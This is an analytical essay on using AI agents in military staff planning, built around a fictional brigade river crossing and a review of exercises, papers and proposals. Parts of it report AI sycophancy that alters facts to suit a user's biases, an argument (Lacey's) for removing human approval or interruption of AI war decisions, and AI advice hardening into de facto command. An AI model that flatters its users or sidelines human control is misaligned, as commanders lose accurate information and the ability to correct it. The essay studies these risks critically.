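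The missing risk assessments are better evidence about whether these agents were really subordinates. The overall agent was supposed to identify risks, but the briefing had no risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley blame on gaps in the instructions. The briefing agent could not have checked the products against the original order because it never received the order. A trained officer knows that a mission analysis briefing needs a risk assessment, even when the person assigning the work forgets to ask for one. Mission command depends on subordinates who can fill such gaps. These agents needed detailed orders, so Weist and Kepley recommend training staffs in "AI tasking". GPT-4.1 was already a year old when their article appeared, and current models may need less instruction.

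### Smaller headquarters

If two people with four agents can do much of the work of 14, a headquarters may need far fewer officers, as Jensen argues in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*. He says Napoleon would recognise the structure of a modern staff, but armies have added so many people to deal with air, space and information that coordinating the staff has become a problem in itself. Large headquarters are also easy to find and attack. Jensen points to the "Graveyard of Command Posts" in Ukraine, where Russian headquarters that stayed in one place were targeted by artillery, missiles and drones. He wants smaller teams whose agents combine intelligence and update estimates, so that officers can spend more time asking what might go wrong.

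DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum* quotes a 2026 Army doctrine note that calls it "suicidal" to use large, static command posts against a modern enemy. At an exercise in Colorado that May, the 4th Infantry Division spread its headquarters across many small sites linked by chat and video. A year earlier it had fought from three large sites, mainly because its satellite dishes were there. One officer needed about 30 minutes to set up or pack up his site. Justin Lynch, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told DefenseScoop that this would not help much against drones that can find and strike a target within seconds.

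A headquarters can also make its forward command post smaller without reducing the whole staff. The U.S. Army's *How Innovation Helps Cavalry Formations Solve Age-Old C2 Challenges* describes a cavalry squadron whose forward command post, the only part of its headquarters inside the exercise area, had 20 people and four vehicles, compared with the usual 35 to 40 people and sometimes 12 or more vehicles. Moving people out of the enemy's reach is a different solution from replacing them with agents, although both leave fewer people near the front.

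*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) proposes three designs for a staff built around AI agents. In the Networked Staff, each section keeps a small human team and an agent for its field, and the agents pass work to one another. The intelligence agent sends its forecast of enemy movements straight to the fires agent, which checks ammunition stocks and drafts a plan for the artillery. Officers review the results before they reach the commander. This design could break down if the links between agents fail, and human review may slow it.

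The Relational Staff replaces the old sections with competing teams of agents. A commander could tell one team to plan a defence of an area and another to plan an early strike to disrupt the enemy's attack, then choose between the plans. This is the closest of the three designs to commanding agents by intent. It depends heavily on the commander, who may ask the teams the wrong questions if he or she lacks enough experience, education and judgement. In the Adaptive Staff, a small human team works through a planning agent, while other agents keep adjusting the plan to changes in supply, readiness and the enemy's likely routes.

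Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff, but their evidence for the ranking is thin. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude evaluated the designs against three Chinese military campaigns, and groups of about ten officers discussed the output in three workshops. Nobody tested the three designs by having real staffs use them to plan an operation. Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results illustrative and ask for a long series of experiments. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a summary of the report, acknowledges support from the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the researchers used. These ties don't make the designs bad, but a company that sells such software has an interest in the conclusion.

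Richards and Arrington would shrink the staff, mainly by cutting the people who produce information. They expect a smaller staff to have more expertise per officer, disperse more easily and give off fewer signals that an enemy can detect. They would try the cuts in one designated headquarters first.

The XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell had about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps used the Maven Smart System to match the performance of what many regard as the most efficient targeting cell in US military history. The system searches satellite images for possible targets and passes each request from the analyst to the officer who approves it and then to the firing unit.

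This is good evidence that software can greatly reduce the number of people a well-defined process needs, but weaker evidence for agents on a planning staff. As Probasco describes it, Maven recognised objects in images and moved requests through fixed steps that soldiers already understood. The corps achieved its result in exercises, while the larger cell had worked in a war. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and soldiers could ask their engineers for changes when an algorithm performed badly in new weather. Counting only the people in the cell may therefore leave out some of the labour that makes its small size possible.

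### What a small staff gives up

Richards and Arrington themselves raise the main practical objection, which is that spare people help a headquarters survive when a network link fails or a section chief dies during a crisis. A staff that looks efficient in peacetime may have nobody to take over when this happens.

The 14 students in the college experiment needed about 70 person-hours for mission analysis. If the agents failed at the start, two officers doing that work by hand would need around 35 hours each, even if they knew every field as well as the larger group did. The brigade at the river has 24 hours to finish the whole order. Five officers could do the analysis in 14 hours, which would still be twice the time allowed for that step.

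Dispersal adds to this risk. Small sites are harder to destroy together, and in the 4th Infantry Division's network the remaining sites could keep communicating after losing one. But the sites need radio or satellite links that an enemy can jam, and soldiers in Colorado faced real jamming. Nichols proposes running models on hardware the unit owns, so that an agent keeps working when the outside connection fails. The agent still won't receive news of what has happened at the river since then, and the hardware can break or run out of power. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can take control when networks fail. Those officers will need regular practice at the work agents do for them every day.

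Wilcox and Metcalf's more fundamental objection, in *AI Command and Staff* (2026), is that mission command is "not subject to automation or agentic staff processing" because it depends on trust, shared understanding and initiative among people. Good commanders know their soldiers' morale and feel bound to them. Good staff officers "own" a problem as if its outcome affected them personally, because soldiers' lives depend on their work. An agent has no such stake in the outcome, even if it can follow an instruction to prefer the safer crossing site.

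Wilcox and Metcalf also doubt that language models can take initiative when something new happens. In an exercise at the U.S. Army War College, students wrote policy proposals after a simulated Chinese cyber-attack without considering Taiwan, and their AI system did not bring it up either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that a model cannot reason its way to a possibility that its data gives it no reason to consider. The exercise is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, since the students missed Taiwan too and the scenario never mentioned it. But it resembles the case of the missing risk assessments, in that the AI did not supply something important that people had left out.

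Wilcox and Metcalf also raise a practical concern about long chains of work. In earlier War College experiments, language models were unreliable at calculation, at reasoning about geography and at remembering long exchanges. An agent does many such tasks in a row without asking, so one mistake can affect everything that follows. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that the technology is improving, but do not think this will settle the question of trust.

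Mission command depends on trust in both directions. A record of good bridging estimates can justify a commander's reliance on an agent's next one. Subordinates also need to trust that the commander will support an honest mistake, which encourages them to take risks and report bad news. That trust has little meaning for an agent, which has no career to protect. This objection to AI subordinates is therefore strongest against agents that would change a plan or commit forces on their own initiative. It is weaker against an agent that keeps an estimate for an engineer, because the engineer still has to care whether the bridge will be there and the agent holds no command.

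### The river crossing with AI subordinates

Before the brigade goes to the river, its staff tests several agents on orders from past exercises and records the results. The engineers' agent qualifies to track bridging and estimate crossing times but fails on march times, so an officer still estimates those. The agents run on a server in one of the brigade's vehicles.

In the first hour of planning, the engineer tells the agent to keep the brigade able to cross at two sites by hour 72, ignore equipment that no unit has confirmed in the past six hours, and report at once if only one bridge remains possible. The agent may question the bridge company but may not ask the division for more equipment. The engineer does not tell it which records to search. By hour 3, the agent has found that two units counted the same set of rafts. It reports that the brigade can open two bridges but has no spare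 sections for repairs.

After mission analysis, the S-3 gives two teams of agents the same intent but different approaches. One team plans a river crossing at a single site and the other plans for two. Both plans place the enemy's artillery on a ridge west of the river. The intelligence and fires agents agree on the position, which makes it look well supported, but they run on the same model and have both treated an old report in an annex as current. The S-2 compares the plans with that morning's drone images and finds the guns two kilometres further east. She corrects both plans and stops the agents from locating artillery without a human check.

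At hour 15, jamming cuts the link to the division. The agents keep working with the information they have, and the engineers' agent marks each figure with its age. An hour later the vehicle's generator fails, and the agents stop. The staff has printed its running estimates every two hours, so the officers continue the wargame on a paper map. There are too few of them to test both plans fully, so they concentrate on the two-site plan and look at the other briefly.

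The commander chooses the two-site plan at hour 20, an hour late. By then the generator is working again. The engineers' agent receives new reports from the bridge company and finds that a section has broken down, leaving enough equipment for only one bridge. It alerts the engineer, who calls the company to confirm, then asks the division for a replacement over the restored link. The division promises one by hour 60. The agents finish the annexes while officers check them, and the commander signs the order at hour 24, accepting the risk that the replacement may arrive late.

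## The case for AI as a partner

In the river-crossing example, the engineer gave an agent a task and waited for the result. Supporters of AI as a partner think this arrangement leaves out much of what makes a staff useful, because officers who know different things often improve a plan by arguing over it. An engineer may propose a crossing site, hear from the S-2 that enemy guns cover it, and suggest another that nobody had considered. Supporters want AI to take part in that argument, and they want armies to design and judge the team of officers and AI as a single thinking system.

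### What a teammate needs

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tried to define what would make an AI part of a team. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a detailed attempt by a National Academies committee for the Air Force Research Laboratory, takes its definition from research on human teams, whose members have different roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. A soldier relies on a map, but the map is not a teammate because it has no role of its own. Officers who brief a commander separately and receive separate orders are not a team either, so even an all-human brigade staff could fail to meet the definition.

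An AI teammate must share the team's goal. Members may also have other goals, as when the S-4 wants to save fuel and the S-3 wants to move quickly, as long as both still work toward a crossing by hour 72. The committee admits that the meaning of "goal alignment" is unclear. The AI and the officers must also depend on each other's work. To predict each other, they need a shared mental model, which is a common understanding of the task, the equipment, and what each member can do and will need next. They must also communicate well enough to get accurate information to the right person at the right time.

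The National Academies committee describes an experiment that shows why prediction matters as much as language. An AI joined a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people then picked up the AI's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. Today's language models are far better at English, but the problem was the AI's failure to anticipate. A logistics AI that writes perfect prose could still fail to warn the engineer about a fuel shortage until somebody asked.

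The committee expects a human-AI team to outperform people or AI alone only if the people can understand and predict the AI, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. It wants people to stay in charge. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of 76 empirical studies, similarly defines an AI teammate as one that directs some of its own behaviour and has a distinct role that others depend on. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) also include interdependence and trust calibration in their survey of the field, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*. But most research on teams, as the committee points out, covers people who work in the same place for a few hours, whereas staff in a dispersed headquarters may have to work together for weeks.

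### The dispute over the word

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks designers should stop calling machines teammates. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he criticises the urge to treat machines as human. He doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate the word promises, and expects users to feel deceived when the machine falls short. He prefers terms that make clear that a machine serves its user's goals. A slide deck on the National Academies website gives three examples. A Bloomberg terminal is a "supertool", a dishwasher is an "active appliance", and the da Vinci surgical system is a "tele-bot" because a surgeon guides its instruments.

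Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, quoted in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, warns that people who treat robots as teammates may become attached to them, misjudge what they are for, and expect them to take responsibility. The last risk is probably the most serious for a staff, because an S-3 who thinks of the AI as a colleague who has "taken care of" the fuel estimate may forget that an officer still has to answer for it. Sarkar (2023) objects that calling AI a collaborator takes credit away from the people whose labour went into building it.

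The National Academies committee replies that military teams already include dogs and sea mammals. Nobody thinks a search dog has the same authority as its handler, or expects it to search the way a person would. The committee also opposes giving AI human-like features, since these mislead people about what it is. It therefore agrees with Shneiderman about who should be in control, and disagrees mainly about whether the team metaphor helps designers. The committee thinks it does, because it gives them a standard to aim for, even though the AI systems of the time fell well short.

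The comparison with dogs is weaker for language models. A dog doesn't write fluent staff English or explain its recommendations, so its handler is less likely to mistake it for a colleague. Shneiderman's warning has therefore become more relevant as models have improved. But his terms have a drawback too, since a designer who thinks of planning software as an appliance may never ask whether it anticipates what the S-4 will need next. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick", a word Shneiderman objects to. An army could sensibly test its software against the committee's criteria and avoid calling it a teammate in front of users.

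### Why checking a plan is harder than checking a tank

C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who directs a research department at the US Army War College, makes the most developed military argument for designing people and AI as one system. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) begins with the usual test of a military AI, which is whether its results are accurate under the conditions it was built for. Pfaff thinks this test works well for software that identifies enemy vehicles. If the software labels a shape in an image as a tank, an operator can check the image, and engineers can retrain the software if the label was wrong.

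Nobody can check a plan in this way before using it. Even afterwards, the result may not show whether the plan was good, because the best available plan may fail and a badly reasoned one may succeed. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as the location of an artillery battery, has a right answer that more data can help to find. Pfaff classes the enemy's intent and the choice of a course of action as mysteries, which have no such answer.

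Following the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, Pfaff next argues that people, tools and their surroundings all share in the thinking done in a headquarters. When soldiers mark new reports on a map, for example, the map holds information that no single officer has to remember, and it affects what they notice next. AI takes over more of this work, including sorting data, finding unusual patterns and suggesting explanations. Since the officers' understanding now depends on the whole arrangement, Pfaff concludes that commanders should evaluate the people, software and procedures together instead of testing the model alone. They should ask whether the combination fits the environment well enough to produce useful understanding and to adapt faster than the enemy. He divides fit into three parts and proposes measures for each in a longer study, *Fighting with Data* (2026).

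*Representational fit* is how well the system collects relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, with acceptable drawbacks. At the river, a display with good representational fit would show how many bridge sections work and how old each report is, without emitting radio signals that reveal the headquarters. Pfaff's measures include the F1 score, which rates how well software detects anomalies. It combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real anomalies detected, as 2PR/(P + R). If ten unusual movements take place near the river and the software raises 12 alarms, eight of them correct, its precision is 0.67, recall 0.8 and F1 score 0.73.

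*Inferential fit* is how well people and software together explain what they see. A good explanation accounts for the evidence, agrees with what the staff already knows, and helps the commander act. Pfaff gives the example of armoured vehicles that are too far apart to be defending and too irregularly spaced to be attacking. Soldiers suggest the formation could be a feint or could be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They tell the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation. The software also searches past reports for a similar case. This is abductive reasoning, which means choosing the most plausible explanation and revising it as evidence arrives.

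*Adaptive fit* is how well the system's output supports timely decisions and how well the system learns from the results. Suppose the first company to reach the river finds deep mud. With good adaptive fit, the staff and its software would correct the crossing times for every unit, then check whether the site is still worth using. Pfaff proposes that staffs score all three kinds of fit in each planning cycle and watch for declines.

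Pfaff's proposal brings back some of the difficulties it is meant to avoid. People would score how plausible an explanation is, although he warns that relying on experience can reinforce their biases. He also accepts that nobody can fully judge a system's fit before acting on its output. He answers that the system only has to be good enough to beat its competitors, just as a predator doesn't need to catch everything it chases. This standard works better for a campaign with many decisions than for a brigade that has one set of bridges and may get only one chance to cross.

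Another of Pfaff's standards, "cognitive resonance", could discourage the disagreement that makes a partner useful. It measures how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). An AI that always recommended what the commander already favoured would score close to 1. Pfaff wants soldiers to question the AI's output, but a staff using this measure would also need to check how often the AI usefully disagreed with them.

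Much of planning still consists of puzzles, such as calculating march times, which the tools at Fort Polk sometimes got wrong. Pfaff proposes fit as a supplement to reliability, and the brigade would need both. He also does not want officers to think of the model as another staff officer. His argument supports partnership in the design of the headquarters and is compatible with Shneiderman's advice about words.

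If people and AI think together, the AI may also influence what kind of war they plan. Peter Layton, in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), expects AI to favour what is easy to count, such as losses and ammunition, over what is not, such as the shock of a surprise attack on an enemy commander. He therefore thinks human-machine teams may drift towards battles of attrition. He suggests that Ukraine's use of the Delta software may have contributed to the more static fighting of 2023, but calls this "conceivable, but unprovable". There are many other possible explanations, including minefields and drones. Layton also argues that designers can decide how much weight to give human and machine thinking, and should do so deliberately.

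### Dividing the work

One proposal is Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. Annett and Giordano, writing for Breaking Defense (2026), argue that people cannot control fast, large-scale AI through separate decisions at identifiable moments. They would instead build authority into the system. According to the abstract of *Synthesized Command & Control*, this means putting the commander's intent and limits inside the AI, where they constrain it continuously. An earlier version, in INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, varies the AI's freedom by task. AI could have more latitude when gathering intelligence, but would need immediate human approval to choose and attack targets.

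In *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) apply SYNTHComm to the MDMP, with complementary roles for commanders, staffs and AI at each stage. Their *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (2026) describes a general division of labour based on the American strategist John Boyd's decision cycle, which consists of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. People would still make the decisions, while machines would do most of the observing, orienting and acting within limits that people set and can change throughout.

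Under this principle, AI would update the brigade's running estimates from receipt of the mission onwards and draft much of the mission analysis. The commander would write the intent that limits the AI's work. AI would then propose courses of action, run through the enemy's responses and fill in the comparison, while staff officers adjusted its limits as they learned more. The commander would choose a plan at the approval step, and AI would draft the order.

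This is closer to supervising a subordinate than to working with a partner. It also has AI do much of the orienting, whereas Pfaff wants people to spend more time interpreting what the machine finds. A commander who keeps the decision but receives a finished interpretation may have little left to decide. Murray and colleagues move people out of the cycle because they are writing about contests over what populations believe, where opinion can change before a staff finishes its analysis. A brigade with 24 hours to plan has more time for officers and AI to interpret the evidence together.

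### British planners and the invasion of Sicily

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded a project on how planners and AI might work together. A government page, *Learning from artificial intelligence with gaming*, describes the project's aim as a "Human Agent Collective" that combines human insight with fast AI agents. The researchers came up with 65 ideas for planning whole operations, above brigade level, and chose eight to develop. *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, Leggatt and colleagues, 2024) reports trials of two of the eight. Two former military planners used a language model to help them with a planning problem based on the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily.

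The first trial used a technique called a pig diagram, which shows how different people see the same thing. A child sees a pig as a pet, a vet sees a patient and a farmer sees income. The planners named an issue and kept talking for the 10 to 15 minutes the AI took to produce a diagram of who had an interest in it and what each might want. The AI found parties the planners had not considered, which led to long discussions about how each might react.

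In the second trial, the AI proposed "decisive conditions", changes that would give the Allies a marked advantage or help achieve the operation's goals. The planners found some of its ideas new and useful, and even the weaker ones led them to explain and defend their own ideas. But some suggestions were too tactical, and others worked backwards from the desired result because the AI had too little data from the planners' analysis of the crux of the problem and its weak points. The planners spent extra time working out where these ideas had come from. They trusted the AI in the first trial more, perhaps because it did an analyst's job rather than the planners' own.

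Turner and colleagues judge the AI by its usefulness, since they think accuracy means little when a problem has no correct answer. They conclude that planners and AI were more effective together than either would have been alone. The trials cannot establish this, because they included no comparison with similar planners working without AI. The two planners also belonged to the research team, already knew the scenario well and had helped create some of the AI's source material. The researchers acknowledge these limits and describe the work as an early step.

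The most partner-like behaviour in the first trial also came from people. Software was supposed to follow the planners' conversation and suggest issues worth analysing, but it was unfinished, so researchers did this instead. The trial therefore shows that planners can use such suggestions, but not that the software could make them. Language models have improved greatly since the trials took place in early 2024, so a repeat might not need researchers to stand in for the software.

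### The Marine Corps exercises

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had a less structured experience. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes five planning exercises there in the 2024–25 academic year. In four of them, a small number of students had access to a language model. Chapa, who taught at the college, and Cantu, who was a student there, based their account on surveys and on usage records from the company that supplied the tool.

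Students used the model most during mission analysis, when they were gathering ideas before sorting and narrowing them. Use fell in later steps, though the students who kept using the model said its answers improved. Those students may have become more skilled with it, or the students who got poor answers may have stopped using it.

Officers also turned to the model more readily outside their own specialty. One Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. He expected to learn the basics of an unfamiliar field from it, but little new about artillery. The final exercise was the largest, so more students could work in their own fields, and they saw less need for the model. Those who did consult it often thought its answers repeated what they already knew.

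The students could also consult one another, and they usually did that instead of asking the model. Many had begun the year eager to try it, but they had little experience and became frustrated when they could not get useful products out of it.

Chapa and Cantu attribute these results to how the teams were organised. They recommend training, prepared prompts, and points in the process where the team must consider the model's output, such as initial mission analysis, comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. The results could also mean that officers don't need an AI partner when they have knowledgeable colleagues.

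The National Academies criteria support their explanation. The model had no role that other planners depended on, and only a few students could use it. A human officer who had no assigned work and spoke only when asked would probably have little influence either. In the Sicily trials, by contrast, the workflow brought the AI's output into the discussion, and the planners talked more as a result. The exercises are therefore evidence that giving a staff an optional tool is not enough to create a partnership.

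Chapa and Cantu do not report whether teams with access to the model planned better than teams without it, so their account is not evidence that a better organised partnership would have produced better plans. Compulsory checkpoints would increase use of the model even if it added nothing. A fair test would give the model a defined job in some teams, leave it out of others, and have judges compare the plans without knowing which teams had used it. The test should also use a current model, since an experienced gunner might learn more from it than from a 2024 model.

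The drop in use among specialists suggests beginning with fields that nobody on the planning team knows well, where an AI has most to offer. One example is protection in the division cell that has no protection planner. But officers who don't know a field are also the least able to tell when the AI is wrong about it.

### The river crossing with AI as a partner

Before the brigade deploys, its executive officer makes the AI solely responsible for listing the assumptions behind the plan and warning the staff when one changes. The officers rely on the list, and the AI relies on their reports of what they have seen. After four exercises together, the officers know that the AI underestimates how much mud slows vehicles, and the AI now sends the engineer any change in bridging without being asked.

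During mission analysis, the S-2 and the AI each list the people who could affect the crossing, then compare lists. The AI has included the operators of a dam 20 kilometres upstream, whom the S-2 had not considered. The engineer calculates that opening the dam's gates would make the current too strong for rafts within three hours. The AI has also listed a railway company, and the S-2 spends 20 minutes finding out that the company closed its line years ago.

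At hour 8, the commander and the planners start arguing at the map about whether to use one site or two. For an hour, nobody looks at the AI's screen. The executive officer expected this and scheduled a stop at hour 9 to ask for the AI's objections. The AI calculates that the second site will run out of fuel by nightfall. The S-4 sees that it has assumed fuel trucks cannot use the northern road, when the division has banned only tracked vehicles. Correcting the error removes the predicted shortage, but the AI points out that both sites now depend on the same road. The S-4 finds another route for half the trucks.

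When the staff in the wargame turns to the dam, the S-2 thinks the enemy will keep the gates shut because a city it holds needs the electricity. The AI suggests that the enemy could open them and accept a short power cut to stop the crossing. Neither can prove the other wrong, so they agree on what evidence would help. The S-2 sends a drone to look for military engineers at the dam, and it finds none.

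The discussion has taken an hour longer than planned, so the executive officer shortens the comparison step. At hour 19, the commander chooses two sites and accepts the risk from the dam. At hour 24, the commander signs the order, which requires the engineer to pull the rafts out of the water if the river rises by 30 centimetres.

At hour 66, it does. The AI alerts the engineer and adds that the gates are still shut in the latest image, so the cause is probably the heavy rain upstream. The engineer pulls the rafts out anyway, because the current is just as dangerous whatever caused it.

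## The case for AI as a supervisor

When the brigade planned the crossing with an AI partner, the executive officer decided when the staff would stop arguing and hear the AI's objections. An AI supervisor would make that decision for the staff. But "supervisor" can mean three different jobs, and an argument for one may give little support to the others. A *coach* watches a planning team and questions or prompts it but cannot tell anyone what to do. A *manager* assigns and sequences the team's work. A *de facto commander* produces the plan that the human commander follows, whoever signs the order.

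### An AI that coaches

A team absorbed in its work often misses its own mistakes, and a junior officer may hesitate to tell a tired colonel that the plan has a flaw. An AI coach has no career to risk by speaking up. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a fictional one, called Niner+, for the commander of a battlegroup, a mixed force of 600 to 1,200 soldiers. Niner+ has trained with the same commander for years. It tracks when the commander tends to outrun supplies, detects when fatigue is affecting decisions, and plays the enemy against each plan. The essay can only suggest what such a coach might be good for. The executive officer of the brigade at Fort Polk tried something more modest by having an AI write difficult questions about the plan.

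DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded more systematic trials through a programme known as ASIST. DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* says the programme aimed to give AI the basic social skills it needs to work with people. Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024) says the programme lasted four years and ran its trials in the video game.

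In one ASIST experiment, teams of three (a medic, an engineer and a transporter) searched a collapsed building for victims. Each team had one of six AI advisers, which watched everything the players did and sent them text messages. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) compares the content of these messages with the teams' scores. Teams scored higher when a larger share of the adviser's messages passed on information (a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or reported progress (0.25). They scored lower when a larger share was encouragement (−0.24). Encouragement made up 30 per cent of all messages, and in one 15-minute trial the adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times. Information made up only 3 per cent.

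Williams and colleagues conclude that the encouragement did harm, but correlations cannot establish this. The advisers may have encouraged teams that were already struggling. Teams that received the most encouragement also received the most messages overall, so the interruptions, rather than the encouragement, could have done the harm.

*Socratic* (2025) gives better evidence that coaching can help, from a trial that compared teams with and without an AI coach on two tasks. The coach interrupted an average of 3.9 times in one task and 2.3 times in the other. The coached teams scored higher, even after the researchers lowered their scores to account for the burden of dealing with the interruptions.

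However, people may not be able to tell whether their AI coach is helping. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analysed 1,160 trials from an ASIST experiment on bomb disposal. Teams with more aptitude for the task and for teamwork thought better of their coach, but a team's performance had no significant effect on its opinion. Officers' praise for an AI coach would therefore be poor evidence that it had improved their plans.

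ASIST is now mostly of historical interest. Its designers restricted players to text and predefined signals so that the advisers would not have to process speech in real time. Current language models can follow a staff's discussion. At the Command and General Staff College, an AI agent has already exposed blind spots in students' courses of action, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*.

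Better conversation also brings a risk of sycophancy. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that the Chinese military's newspaper sees a "severe threat" in models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. An agent like Niner+ would have years to learn how its commander thinks, and in that time it could also learn what its commander likes to hear.

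### An AI that runs the staff's work

The order in which a staff works affects the plan. If planners choose a crossing site before the S-2 has located the enemy's guns, they may have to start again. An executive officer tracks dozens of such dependencies and has to sleep. An AI manager could reschedule the work whenever a report arrived and notice when nobody was working on a task the plan required.

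Major Alex Noll, a student at the college, and Richard McConnell, a professor there, describe a prototype in *Designing AI Integration* (2026). One copy of Anthropic's Claude acts as chief of staff and assigns work to eight others, each covering a field such as fires or sustainment. The chief of staff's instructions take it through the seven steps of the MDMP and require it always to consult intelligence before manoeuvre and to ask sustainment whether a course of action is feasible. So far it directs only other AI agents, so the prototype cannot show how officers would respond to deadlines from a machine.

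An AI did set work for officers in another exercise at the college. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Thad Weist describes two weeks in which 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division during a river crossing. A division takes its direction from a corps, but the cell playing the corps consisted of one Medical Service officer with little experience of targeting. The faculty gave an AI the corps order, Army manuals and the students' briefings. The AI then produced much of what a corps would send, including intelligence updates, damage reports and news of neighbouring divisions. When one of those divisions fell 12 hours behind in the simulation, the AI issued two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open beside it. It also reported new rocket launchers near the crossing sites, which the students had to look for.

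By the third day, the AI was forecasting the enemy's movements five days ahead. Its summaries averaged 20 pages, while those from earlier years had rarely exceeded three. The AI's summaries also included an updated commander's intent, so 61 people were planning under direction that an AI had drafted.

This is a good way for a staff to practise without needing a real corps headquarters, but it's weak evidence that an AI could run one. A real corps can be wrong about where the enemy's rockets are, whereas the AI invented much of the battle, so its reports had no independent facts to match. It also based later forecasts on its own earlier summaries, which could have compounded any mistake. Weist doesn't measure whether the students planned better, and he warns that such systems can produce long but shallow documents that officers accept under time pressure.

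Giving an AI a senior role does not make it a supervisor. Noll's group had no intelligence officer, so the students cast Claude as the intelligence and operations staff of a corps and asked it which of five plans the enemy was following. After 40 reports, Claude put the chance of an envelopment at 60 to 65 per cent and the chance of an attack elsewhere at 30 to 35 per cent. The students thought it had given too little weight to the enemy's bridging equipment on the second route. They let it continue as a contrary voice and made it defend its conclusions, so in practice they used it as a sparring partner.

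### The argument from speed

In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars. He argues that any military that insists on letting people approve or interrupt AI's decisions will lose.

Lacey expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, by 2035 at the latest. He thinks a version specialised for war is inevitable even if general AI takes longer. In his scenario, two armies with such systems would each direct thousands of drone swarms. Every loss would change what the other swarms should do next, and the machines would respond in microseconds. If one side paused for a person to think, the other would destroy its forces during the pause. People would therefore have to give their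 direction before the fighting began, in a statement of intent that Lacey calls humanity's last order and that every AI agent would follow until the war ended.

Lacey argues for AI control of the fighting but keeps people heavily involved in the planning, which leaves them more to do than his title suggests. People would still decide whether to start a war, although AI could defend against an attack without permission. Teams of officers and AI would write the intent in peacetime, after testing variations in thousands of simulations. Lacey wants those officers to understand war in more detail than any previous staff, because he expects the decisive battles to end before anyone can learn from them. He concedes that AGI may fail in situations outside its training data, and that soldiers will still have to hold ground.

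His evidence for speed also comes from the fighting. He says the Maven Smart System made targeting five times faster and Claude sped it up a further tenfold, which let US forces plan and carry out over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. Like the XVIII Airborne Corps's results with Maven, these figures concern targeting, not planning.

But Lacey's plan could weaken human control even without time pressure. He expects the commander's intent to run to tens of thousands of pages, whereas the Army's version is short enough for subordinates to remember. At two minutes a page, reading 20,000 pages would take about 667 hours, so most commanders would have to ask the AI what their own intent contained.

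### How advice becomes an order

An AI could also become the de facto commander without anyone having chosen this. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect many human-machine teams to resemble minotaurs, with a machine's head and human bodies. They are responding to the analyst Paul Scharre, who compared such teams to centaurs because a human head directs the machine's strength. AI has improved faster at thinking than robots have at handling objects or crossing mud, so armies can replace the people who choose targets before they can replace the people who load the guns. In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides which items workers fetch.

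Soldiers will tend to trust an AI that is generally reliable. If it also draws on many more sensors than they can, ignoring its advice may endanger everyone around them. Sparrow and Henschke think its advice will eventually acquire "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". They see a moral case for allowing this, because commanders have a duty to prevent friendly fire and to avoid exposing their troops to needless risk.

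Most of their examples involve gun crews, infantry squads and logistics. The argument seems to fit a headquarters even better, because planning is almost entirely mental work. Yet they describe an AI general as "not yet feasible", since simulations represent terrain, weapons and people too poorly for AI to learn command from them. They also admit that their contrast is "overdrawn". An AI that leads a squad may itself take orders from a human officer, so the same force can look like a minotaur at one level and a centaur at another.

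The essay on The Cove describes how an AI partner might become a supervisor in a headquarters. The commander has known the intelligence officer for a few weeks and the AI agent, Niner+, for years, so when the two disagree, the commander will probably believe Niner+. The rest of the staff gradually matters less. If the commander is killed, the successor may inherit an agent with far more knowledge of the battlegroup and instinctively defer to it. The essay presents this as a danger of the partnership it otherwise recommends.

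China has put an AI in command, but only in simulations. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* (Stephen Chen, 2024) describes a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. It held supreme command in computer war games involving every branch of the armed forces, and its designers gave it a human commander's experience, personality and flaws. They confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead real forces.

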